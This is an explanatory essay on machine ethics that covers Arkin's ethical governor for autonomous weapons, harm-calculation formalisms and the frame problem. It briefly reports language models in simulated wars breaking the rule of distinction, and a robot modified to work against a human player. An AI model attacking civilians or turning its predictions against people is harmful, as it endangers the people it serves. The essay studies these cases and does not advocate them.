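In the other, harder scenario, an enemy convoy is in the second kill zone, with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the convoy as a target, and a rule obliges the system to engage convoys. The governor then searches for a way to attack with the GBU-12. It rejects positions where the bomb would damage the hospital, because the law of war forbids that, or the flats, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. Eventually it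 finds a position that damages neither building and allows the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

Under the rules, being near a cemetery protected the soldiers completely, whereas being near a hospital only limited where the bomb could land. With the example radii, a building 600 feet from the impact would be outside the 500-foot radius for structural damage but well inside the 2,000-foot radius within which non-combatants may be hurt. A strike that spares the hospital building might therefore still hurt its patients, unless the walls protect them.

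Because the governor starts with the most effective weapon, it never compares the bomb with missiles that might spare the taxi. A Hellfire endangers non-combatants only within 20 feet, so it might well have left the taxi unharmed, but its chance of stopping the convoy is 20%. Four missiles, if their chances were independent, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might accept those odds to save the people in the taxi, or might decide that the convoy would scatter after the first shot. If someone had scored the convoy 1 instead of 2, the table would have forbidden any collateral damage, and the governor would have rejected the bomb and tried the missiles.

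### When the estimate turns out to be wrong

The governor relies on estimates made before firing. For the times when they are wrong, Arkin and colleagues added an "ethical adaptor", which keeps a running score that they call guilt. They stress that the word refers to a number and that the robot doesn't feel anything. After each attack the robot estimates the damage it actually did, and if this exceeds the earlier estimate by more than a set margin, the score rises by:

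Guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* measures how bad the outcome was. It is a weighted sum of friendly casualties, non-combatant casualties, non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and excess damage to civilian buildings, plus an adjustment from the operator. *θ* is a threshold set for each robot, and *a* is a scaling factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose the governor expected one civilian death, which the target's importance allowed, but two people died. If each death counts 1 and each death beyond the limit counts another 2, *β* is 4. With *θ* and *a* both at 1, guilt rises by 3. If the robot loses its bombs when guilt passes 2, it must continue with only its missiles and gun. Further errors disable these too, and a robot with no weapons left can only do jobs such as reconnaissance. The guilt score never falls during a mission, although an operator can override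 it.

The factor *a* is lower for more important missions. If it were 0.5 in this example, guilt would rise by only 1.5 and the robot would keep its bombs. A more important mission therefore lets the robot accept more civilian harm when deciding whether to attack, and also reduces the consequences if the harm is worse than expected.

### What the design takes as given

The governor takes as given that the robot has identified its target, but much of the legal difficulty lies in making that identification. The designers called accurate identification "a major assumption" of their research. Arkin and colleagues later acknowledged that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but expected better sensors and faster processing to solve the problem eventually. Dennis and Fisher point out that in the simulations, the scenario supplied the information. In *Criticizing Ethics According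 to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the crucial question about the governor is how anyone could ensure that it classifies situations correctly.

Distinction is a classification problem for a computer, and its difficulty depends on who is present as well as on the sensor. A system might correctly label 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. If 95 of every 100 people in view are fighters, only about 1 in 360 of those it labels as fighters will be a civilian. If only 5 in 100 are fighters, half of those it labels as fighters will be civilians. The same machine could therefore be tolerable in a closed military strip but appalling in a town, which is a good reason for Arkin's limits on where such weapons should be used.

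Some kinds of distinction are much easier than others. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) expect that machines will be able to tell military aircraft from civilian ones in the near future. But they think it will remain difficult to recognise when a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting and has therefore lost protection from attack.

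The governor also receives its necessity score from a human being, Arkin told Robohub. The score represents half of the proportionality judgement, and the governor has no way to check it. If a commander gives a convoy a 2 in the morning and the convoy has broken down by noon, the score is still 2 until a person changes it.

The table then replaces weighing. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportionate. Arkin's governor has a proportionality step, but that step estimates damage and looks up whether people have already accepted that much.

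### Could a computer do the weighing?

Setting limits in advance may be justified. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) draws on the non-combatant casualty value, a concept from US military practice, to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) defends a "price tag" approach, in which people assign an acceptable amount of collateral damage to each type of military hardware. It argues that this approach would give acceptable results in much of conventional warfare if combined with keeping the weapons away from civilians or having commanders judge particular strikes beforehand.

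A fixed limit on the civilian deaths accepted to destroy a target works best when the target's value is stable, as in a long war of attrition where each side wants to destroy as many tanks as it can. It works less well when the value depends on circumstances. Few people would accept as many civilian deaths to destroy a tank waiting for spare parts as to destroy an identical tank about to fire on a hospital.

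Zurek and colleagues propose something closer to weighing. Their framework for a hypothetical targeting system follows the steps that NATO commanders go through before an attack, with a separate module for each legal test. It gives numbers to military advantage and to the harm done to civilians, using expected values because nobody can be certain of the outcome. Three of the tests then become comparisons:

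- **Precautions:** if several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one whose attack would cause the least harm.
- **Proportionality:** reject an attack if the harm is too great for the advantage, with a ratio, *p*, marking the limit.
- **Minimisation:** of all the feasible options, choose the one with the most advantage per unit of harm.

Minimisation could change the outcome for the taxi. Suppose stopping the convoy is worth 100 points. The expected advantage is then 90 for the bomb and 59 for four missiles. If the expected harm is 2 for the bomb and 0.5 for the missiles, the ratios of advantage to harm are 45 and 118, so the system would choose the missiles. The framework also lets commanders set a minimum advantage that an option must reach, which would rule out a harmless but useless attack that the ratio alone could favour.

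Someone still has to choose *p*. Zurek and colleagues note that any commander would prefer 5 civilian deaths to 10, but that commanders could reasonably disagree about whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians in it. The legal test is what a reasonable attacker would have decided in the circumstances, which allows a range of answers. A program needs a single *p*, so whoever chooses it picks one commander's judgement from that range, and the program applies it in every attack.

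Zurek and colleagues conclude that such a system would have to be a hybrid. Machine learning could classify what the sensors detect, but explicit rules should carry out the legal tests so that people can check the reasons afterwards. The governor divides the work in much the same way. Zurek and colleagues' system would repeat the tests more as an attack approaches, and the attack is not permitted if anything changes that undermines an earlier conclusion. They describe the structure of the system, not a working weapon.

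The governor never became a working weapon either. It was demonstrated only in simulation. Arkin's team aimed to prove a concept that others might use, and he told Robohub that they had not intended to field it. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use the system.

### The governor in a therapy room

Arkin's laboratory next applied the architecture to health care. Parkinson's disease can leave people unable to move their facial muscles normally, so a patient may look blank or uninterested when they aren't. Caregivers can misread this, which harms the relationship. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) presents a governor for a robot that sits in on sessions between patient and caregiver and intervenes when someone's dignity is at risk.

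The new version keeps the stage that turns sensor data into statements, but replaces the constraints with if-then rules. The military governor only had to permit or block an action that another component had proposed. The robot mediator has to choose something to say or do, and the right response to shouting is different from the right response to silence. There are six rules:

| What sets off the rule | What the robot does |
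|---|---|
| The patient shouts, uses foul language or keeps interrupting (three rules) | Turns to the patient and suggests calming down |
| The patient stays silent for too long | Asks how the patient feels, or tells a joke |
| The patient leaves the seat for too long | Asks the patient to come back |
| Either person is in danger | Says it isn't safe and asks them to stop |

Each rule needs a measurable sign. To detect shouting, the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes and then looks for speech that stays well above it. To detect an interruption, it checks whether the patient speaks over the caregiver, but ignores sounds such as "uh-huh". If several rules apply at once, the robot puts safety first. It records which responses failed so it doesn't keep repeating them.

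The domain is narrow and a misjudged silence won't kill anyone, but the robot's rules still involve debatable moral choices. Five of the six rules apply only to the patient, although a caregiver can also shout. One treats staying until the end of the session as the patient's obligation, whereas in MedEthEx a competent patient's wish to stop would have counted as a reason to let them stop.

Much of the guidance on anger came from a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse, and those patients have different reasons to be angry than people with Parkinson's. An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's reviewed the rules and warned that the robot's interventions must not blame patients, so Shim and Arkin revised them.

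By 2017 the team had put this governor on a humanoid robot. According to the project's page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the team filmed the robot intervening in staged sessions, showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about whether its responses were appropriate. The interviews tested what viewers thought of the robot, not whether it helped people with Parkinson's.

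### Later governors

Other groups kept the separate check but changed how it works. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Lab built "consequence engines", which simulate what will happen after each possible action. According to Dennis and Fisher, the engines score each action by how close it would bring people and the robot to danger and how close it would bring the robot to its goal. This lets the robot leave its own task to intercept someone heading for danger, which a simple veto could not make it do. The engines ran on small physical robots.

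Dennis and Fisher's group built ETHAN, a system that ranks plans for an unmanned aircraft by the ethical principles they would break. The group used model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to prove that ETHAN picks a plan that breaks a principle only when every other available plan is worse. The proof covers the choice between plans and assumes that each plan's effects are labeled correctly.

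This line of work continued into 2026, mostly in care and industry. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) tested written rules on ARI, a humanoid robot that guides people through exercises. Under one rule, the robot pauses to ask whether the user wants to rest, stop or continue. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises earlier governors for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes a running total of "mechanical guilt" for a machine's behaviour. Arkin's adaptor already kept a similar total, but only for damage after weapons were fired.

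Such checks could now also be applied to language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* put several now-dated models in charge of simulated conflicts, and the models broke the rule of distinction in 16.7% to 66.7% of runs. A separate component with a veto might have stopped some of those attacks, if it could recognise the targets as civilian.

Language models can also be part of the governor. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small one on written examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and used it to check the tasks of a simulated robot arm. The model reads a description of the task, and the governor turns its output into a risk score:

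Risk = 0.6 × (probability that the task is unsafe) + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance of the probabilities)

If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead. This governor can handle tasks that nobody wrote a rule for, but its classifier was right only about 73% of the time. It passed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable examples (about a third). The 2009 governor has no comparable error rate, because every target in its scenarios was already correctly identified.

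## How can a machine calculate harm?

All of these governors need some measure of harm. Arkin's added up the people and buildings that a weapon would probably hit. But when people say that somebody did harm, they are usually comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous foot does a lot of damage, but few people would say she harmed the patient if he would otherwise have died.

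The everyday definition of harm, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, is that an act harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. To apply this definition, a machine would only have to predict how well the person will fare with the act and without it, then take the difference. But the definition gives strange answers in some simple cases. The philosopher Ben Bradley, quoted at the start of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved concepts.

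### Where the everyday definition fails

In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs one of two neighbouring camps without knowing which belongs to rebels and which to refugees, and it hits the refugees. The rebels were about to attack the same camp and would have killed everyone in it, so the bomb left nobody worse off than they would have been without it. According to the everyday definition, the drone harmed no one. This problem is called preemption, because one cause does the damage just before another would have done it.

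The definition also counts every failure to benefit someone as a harm. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so under this definition Batman has harmed him, as has everyone else who owns golf clubs and didn't give them to Robin.

Whether an action counts as harm also depends on the choice of baseline, the situation with which the actual one is compared. If a diner in the United States leaves no tip, an American might well say that the diner harmed the waiter, because waiters there depend on tips and nearly always get them. In European countries where waiters don't expect a tip, leaving none doesn't harm anyone.

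People usually judge such cases without a definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues argue that autonomous systems need a formal definition because they lack an informal understanding of harm.

### Two formal definitions

Two groups proposed definitions of harm in 2022, both using causal models. A causal model is a list of variables with an equation for each, showing how its value depends on the others. To work out what would have happened, a program changes one variable and recalculates only the variables affected by the change.

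Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, stay close to the everyday definition, but the user has to name a default action for comparison. Utility is a number for how well off the person is:

Harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The "max" stops the chance of a gain from cancelling out the chance of a loss. Benefit is the same formula with the subtraction reversed. In the golf example, the default is that Batman keeps his clubs, which is what he did, so the harm is zero. If he worked in a golf shop and Robin had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm Robin.

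Beckers and colleagues ask for a default utility instead, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the person ends up below the default utility;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their follow-up, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), turns this into an amount:

Harm = max(0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative outcome) − actual utility)

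If there are several alternatives, the harm is measured against the one that gives the largest figure. Suppose a waiter can expect $20 on a $100 bill, but the diner has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The harm is $4, not $19, because she could not have left $20.

To handle preemption, both groups hold the backup cause fixed as it actually was. The rebels didn't attack the refugees. If the program keeps that fact fixed and removes the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb harmed them.

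The groups disagree about who decides what to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues let the person asking the question choose which causal paths to count. Beckers and colleagues use a definition under which an event counts as a cause if it makes a difference to the outcome when at least one set of facts is held fixed. They object that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the answer.

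Richens and colleagues reply that the search finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning, and his officer can try to rescue him or not. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The search can hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot, and then suppose that the officer had attempted the rescue. In that case the second sniper wouldn't have fired either, and the soldier would have lived. The search therefore counts the officer's staying put as harm, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

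Being free to choose which causal paths count toward harm creates a problem. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who takes $1 from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from taking $2, and a woman who shoots Bob dead to save him from being tortured to death. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and many would say that the woman didn't, yet the same equations describe both stories. Richens and colleagues conclude that "did she harm him?" has no single answer until someone says whether they mean the direct effect or the total effect. A lawyer can settle that after the event, but the designers of a machine that has to act on the answer must settle it beforehand.

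Whether a machine has harmed someone can also depend on which options the model includes. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its way, steers into the safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have meant hitting the other car and injuring him more. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. The manufacturer had left the option out because its standard gave drivers ten seconds to respond and the crash was eight seconds away.

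### Two drugs with the same survival rate

The difference between harm and bad outcomes is easiest to see in an example that Richens and colleagues use. Half the patients with a disease recover without treatment. Drug A also cures 60% of the others and does nothing to the rest. Drug B cures everyone of the disease, but 20% of patients die from a reaction to it, which is just as likely in people who would have recovered anyway. For every 1,000 patients:

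| | No treatment | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A machine that looks only at survival can't choose between the drugs. But compared with no treatment, drug A harms nobody, while drug B kills 100 people who would have lived and saves 100 more of the others than drug A does. For both drugs, benefit minus harm is 300, which equals the number of extra survivors compared with no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds, so a machine that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal amount of extra benefit.

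To make a machine more reluctant, they subtract a penalty:

Score = expected utility − λ × expected harm

The number λ (lambda) sets how averse to harm the machine is. If survival is worth 1 and λ is 1, drug A scores 0.8 and drug B scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the machine chooses A.

The penalty can lead the machine to choose a drug with which more patients die. Suppose chemists improve drug B so that it kills only 15% of patients. Now 850 in every 1,000 survive, 75 die who would have lived untreated, and the score is 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775. The machine still chooses drug A, although 50 more patients in every 1,000 will die. Someone who takes "first, do no harm" seriously may accept this, but it is a large loss of life, and it isn't apparent from λ until someone works through the numbers.

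Sometimes a machine can reduce harm with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, based on data from clinical trials. The dose with the best average effect on symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect. Harm here meant worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug, and it excluded side effects because the utility function didn't include them.

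Aversion to harm is also different from aversion to risk. In another example, Alice has $80 in an investment with a very uncertain return, and her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a certain $10. A program that maximises her average return multiplies the stake by 20. A program that penalises uncertainty never picks the certain $10, however its penalty is set, because it penalises the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them and would shrink or cancel her investment rather than take the $10. A program that is averse enough to harm takes the $10.

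Richens and colleagues also prove that for any objective based only on actions and outcomes, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the machine will do needless harm, even if it is retrained. The proof does not establish that a machine is likely to encounter such a change.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues get different figures for the same two drugs. They compare each drug with every alternative and take a cure as the default, since effective drugs exist. Drug B kills 20% of patients and harms all of them, including those whom the disease would have killed later, because the drug killed them first. Drug A fails to save 20% of patients and harms the four-fifths of them whom drug B would have saved, or 16% of all patients.

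They also object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues' machine wouldn't close the hospital for that reason alone, because it weighs harm against expected utility. If drug B were the only drug available, the machine would give it as long as λ was below 3. Above 3, it would treat nobody, and 300 more patients in every 1,000 would die. The aripiprazole example used λ values of 10 and 100.

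Richens and colleagues answer that people normally measure a medicine's harms against a placebo. If drug A helps some patients less than drug B would have, they argue, it is odd to call that a harm rather than a smaller benefit. Each side seems right about a different question. A regulator wants to know what a drug does to the people who take it, while a grieving family may want to know whether the doctor could have chosen a better one.

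### What a trial cannot show

The table depends on knowing how many of the patients who died on drug B would have recovered without it. No trial can observe this, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. A trial of drug B would show 80% survival with the drug and 50% without. The 200 patients who died might all have died anyway, in which case the drug harmed nobody, or they might all have lived without it. The harm could therefore be anything from 0 to 20%. A trial of drug A would produce the same survival figures, so its range is the same. We can tell the drugs apart in the example because we are told how they work.

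Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, therefore offer another definition, "interventionist harm". A treatment harms a patient if, given what is known about that patient, the expected outcome is worse with treatment than without it. A good trial can measure this. Neither drug harms anyone under this definition, which would be hard to explain to the family of someone who died from drug B. Sarvet and Stensrud still think the definition is closer to how medical ethics treats uncertain outcomes. A doctor who gives an accepted treatment has taken due care, even though some patients would have done better on another.

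Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, consider utilities that depend on what would have happened under each option. They show that data can determine the expected value of such a utility in every population only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. When there are only two options, a utility of that kind ranks them the same way as some ordinary utility. A machine choosing whether to treat can therefore give extra weight to harm only by relying on assumptions that the trial can't check or by working with a range of possible expected values.

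### Russian roulette and other objections

Suppose someone has to play Russian roulette and can choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Everyone would choose the second gun, but Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) show in *Russian roulette* that a machine with a strong enough aversion to harm would not choose it.

Suppose the first gun is the default, and a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved by switching. The chance that the player would survive the first gun but die with the second is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The chance that switching saves the player is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. If a death caused counts as 1 and a life saved as ½, the value of switching is ½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the machine keeps the first gun even though it is more likely to kill the player.

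Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest working out each gun's survival probability first and applying the double weight afterwards. Switching then has a positive value of ½ × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. But they don't think the original calculation is always silly. Two antidotes for a fatal snakebite could have the same failure rates as the guns, with one failing in the sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition and the other in the seventh who have a different one. Switching antidotes would then kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, and some doctors might hesitate over that. A machine would need information about whether the chance lies in the gun or in the patients, which survival figures alone don't provide.

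Koch and colleagues defend the original calculation with a case from criminal justice. A judge can release a defendant or demand cash bail. If 5/6 of released defendants and 6/7 of those on bail avoid being arrested again, and the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who dislikes the harm that the state does through bail could reasonably prefer release. Koch and colleagues also answer the charge that harm aversion is incoherent, by proving that such preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they cover everything that would have happened under each option. They don't suggest that the deadlier gun is a good choice, and their proof doesn't make it one, since a utility that suits a courtroom may make no sense in another setting.

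With three or more options, a different problem can arise. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine these results for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
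| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover, with no side effects |

Death ranks as the worst outcome, followed by the extensively resistant form of the disease, the less resistant form, latent infection, and the two kinds of recovery. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A machine that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many people as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than they were with no treatment.

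The circle appears because the rule counts patients, not how much each gains or loses, and because the baseline changes at every step. Sawant and Stensrud would compare average utilities instead. Richens and colleagues' score also avoids the circle, since it compares every treatment with one fixed default and gives each a single number. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with programs that learn by trial and error, separates the "harm rate", the share of people whom an action leaves worse off than another action would, from the "harm value", the expected loss.

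### Adding up harm to different people

Most decisions affect several people, and the obvious method is to add up the harm to each. The Andersons gave up on utilitarianism partly because it can favour killing one person to save five. Beckers and colleagues think a harm calculation can avoid this result. Five patients need transplants, and a surgeon could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by. If the default for everyone is to continue in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so the machine leaves him alone.

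This result depends on the choice of default. If the default were that everyone stays alive, leaving Billy alone would harm five people and killing him would harm only one, so killing him would result in less total harm. The formula favours sparing Billy only if someone has already decided that the patients have no claim on his organs.

Adding up harms also leaves out who suffers them. People would feel differently about a policy that harmed 1,000 people at random and one that harmed 1,000 people from the same poor minority. Beckers and colleagues add a penalty when the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount. Someone has to list the groups in advance and choose the size of the penalty.

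Beckers and colleagues' treatment of small risks is less convincing. In one example, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of death, so the expected-harm calculation favours the slower speed. Most people prefer to drive faster, so they let the machine treat such a small probability as zero. This reproduces what people choose, but people can be badly wrong about small risks. As they mention, many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and more people died as a result.

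### A robot that simulates what will happen

A robot has to make predictions in real time, which none of these definitions requires. Winfield's group in Bristol, whose consequence engines came up earlier, gave a small wheeled robot a simulation of itself, its surroundings and the other robots nearby. Winfield and Vanderelst later used this approach in other robots. They contrast it with that of Arkin's governor, which checks logical statements.

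In *Towards an ethical robot*, by Winfield, Blum and Liu, the danger is a hole in the floor. The robot simulates its possible actions and scores each one for itself and for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A collision scores 4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself and continues its task. Otherwise it takes the action that is safest for the person. Suppose someone is walking towards the hole. If the robot stands still, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it drives into the person's path, they collide and both score 4, so the robot does that.

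This calculation has no default action. The robot tries to prevent the worst outcome for the person, whoever or whatever would cause it, so it doesn't distinguish between harming people and failing to help them. That is why Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, could say that it appeared to implement Asimov's First Law, including the part about inaction. This causes no trouble in an arena with one hole, but in a city the robot would have Moor's problem of endless harm to prevent.

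Other small robots stood in for people and moved towards the hole without being able to detect it. When there was only one, the rescuer left its route and intercepted it. The team then sent two towards the hole at once. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times and both of them 3 times. In the other 14 runs it saved neither, although it had time to save one. It would start towards one robot, detect the other, turn round, and run out of time.

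The robot kept recalculating, and when two people are in equal danger, a tiny change in position can reverse its choice. The scores gave it no reason to finish what it had started. A rule to stick with its first choice might have saved more robots, but that rule governs when to stop calculating, which none of the definitions of harm covers. Winfield called the robot "minimally ethical" and didn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

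Winfield thinks an ethics based on consequences suits robots because a simulation can estimate them. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, he writes that it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. But a robot that can predict what will hurt people can also use the prediction against them. Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), using a humanoid robot called Walter and a game in which a player has to choose the button that brings a reward. Walter had the correct answer and predicted where the player was going. If she headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed to the other.

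Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that evaluated how desirable each result was. Walter now went to the rewarded button and ignored what the player wanted. In a further version, it became aggressive and worked against her. Its knowledge of the game and its method of prediction did not change. This is a reason to protect that line from tampering and not to treat accurate prediction of harm as evidence that a machine is safe.

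### What people have to supply

The hospital robot described earlier has to deliver an urgent drug, but there is a crowd in the corridor and a stretcher on the only other route. A simulation could estimate how late the drug would arrive by each route and how long the stretcher would have to wait. Before the robot could calculate harm from those estimates, someone would have to tell it who counts. The patient waiting for the drug and the patient on the stretcher surely count, but perhaps the visitors in the corridor count only if the robot might knock them over.

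Someone would also have to decide which outcomes are worse, and by how much. Ten more minutes of pain, a bruised visitor and a delayed operation would all need scores on the same scale, much as Winfield's team had to score a collision as 4 and a fall as 10.

The robot would still need a default outcome to compare the result with. If the default is that the drug arrives on time, every delay harms the patient. If the default is that the patient waits until a nurse is free, a robot that arrives late may not have harmed anyone. The hospital could defend either default, and it couldn't decide between them by improving the simulation.

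## What happens when a case falls outside what the designers foresaw?

The hospital robot's designers knew that their problem involved a late drug, a crowd and a stretcher. Bounded morality in Arkin's sense depends on the machine meeting only the kinds of cases its designers had in mind, but those kinds have no clear boundary.

Suppose a sentry robot warns anyone who enters a closed strip of land and treats anyone who ignores the warning as hostile. One night a man runs across the strip carrying an injured child and doesn't stop. The robot correctly detects a person in the strip who has ignored a warning. It would have to register that the child matters to recognize that it wasn't built for this kind of case, but its designers didn't program it to look for children.

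MedEthEx has the same weakness. For the patient who was terrified of needles, its rule recommended trying again to persuade her. If the ward has only one dose left and another patient needs it more, the right recommendation may be different. The program has no score for justice, so it would give the same recommendation without any warning.

Engineers can add a detector that measures how far a new input lies from the examples a system learned from, but what looks unusual to a sensor may not be morally unusual. Snow changes almost everything a camera records but may not change whom the robot should stop. When an enemy raises his hands, only a small part of the image changes, but he is now surrendering and should be treated as a prisoner. A detector that reacted to the hands and ignored the snow would already need some way to tell what matters morally.

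### Knowing which facts matter

This difficulty is a version of the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for a puzzle in logic. A program that reasons about an action has to know what the action leaves unchanged, and nobody can list all of that. Philosophers later used the name for the broader problem of how a reasoner can tell which facts bear on a decision without examining every fact.

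People usually ignore irrelevant facts without noticing. A guard ignores the colour of a stranger's jacket unless medics wear that colour, and ignores the date unless a ceasefire began at midnight. Almost any fact could matter in some situation, so a complete list of relevant facts would include nearly everything.

In a narrow domain, designers can avoid the frame problem by choosing the relevant facts beforehand, though this doesn't solve it. The ethical governor reasons only with the kinds of statement its designers gave it, which keeps the program fast and lets people check it. But if those statements can't express a fact that matters, the governor can't discover that it matters by going through them.

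In driving, the missing fact can be as small as a glance. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes a driver who has the right of way and sees a cyclist approaching from the left. The driver waits if the cyclist is riding fast and avoiding eye contact, but may go ahead if the cyclist looks at the driver and slows down. A car's sensors can detect the cyclist, but the car also has to interpret the glance. Local customs make this harder. In the "Pittsburgh left", a driver turns left across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green, if the oncoming driver is willing to wait. An automated car has to tell this apart from bad driving.

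Schraagen doubted that self-driving technology would deliver what was promised, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. They mostly stay inside areas their operators have mapped and tested, so they are fairly good evidence that a bounded approach can work. Language models have also supplied much of the common sense that Moor thought computers lacked. A current model shown the scene in the strip would probably mention the child. The sentry's designers would still have to decide how the robot should respond to that observation and design it to do so.

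### Can written law mark the edge?

War might seem to have clearer limits than driving, because its rules are written down. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following those rules is much harder than people tend to think, because people are so good at it. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

One difficulty is that rules come in different kinds. A computer instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" leaves nothing to interpret. A moral rule such as "treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without describing any of them. Laws fall at many points between these extremes, and they may forbid, require or permit. A program that handles one kind of rule well may have no way to represent another.

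The meaning of a law can also depend on a single word. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The rule could be very restrictive or restrict very little, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman has a similar problem when he tells his son not to hit people. He means something closer to "never hit anyone unless they are hurting you", and he struggles to say exactly when hitting is justified.

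The hardest requirement is to read each law together with the rest. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, and a 1956 US Army manual says it also rules out offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive". A program given only the 1907 sentence could not work out either prohibition.

Schieman's example of medical vehicles shows how following a rule can fail to serve its purpose. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counterinsurgencies, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving life-saving care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. But the protection is meant to help the wounded, and an unmarked car full of wounded people serves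 that purpose as well as an ambulance does. A machine that checks only for the emblem would not detect this conflict between the rule and its purpose.

To handle the variety of laws, Arkin proposes encoding only the few that a mission needs. That helps with the number and kinds of rules, but not with the unmarked car, where the machine would need to know why the rule exists.

Another answer is that a weapon doesn't have to follow the law as a lawyer does, as long as its behaviour complies with it. Schieman has some sympathy for this, since civilians would benefit from a machine's compliance whatever the reason for it. But he worries about machines that learn from examples of lawful conduct. Such a machine might learn never to target civilians, or it might learn not to target them only in circumstances like those in the examples. Both rules fit the same data, and engineers can't reliably tell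 from the trained system which one it has learned.

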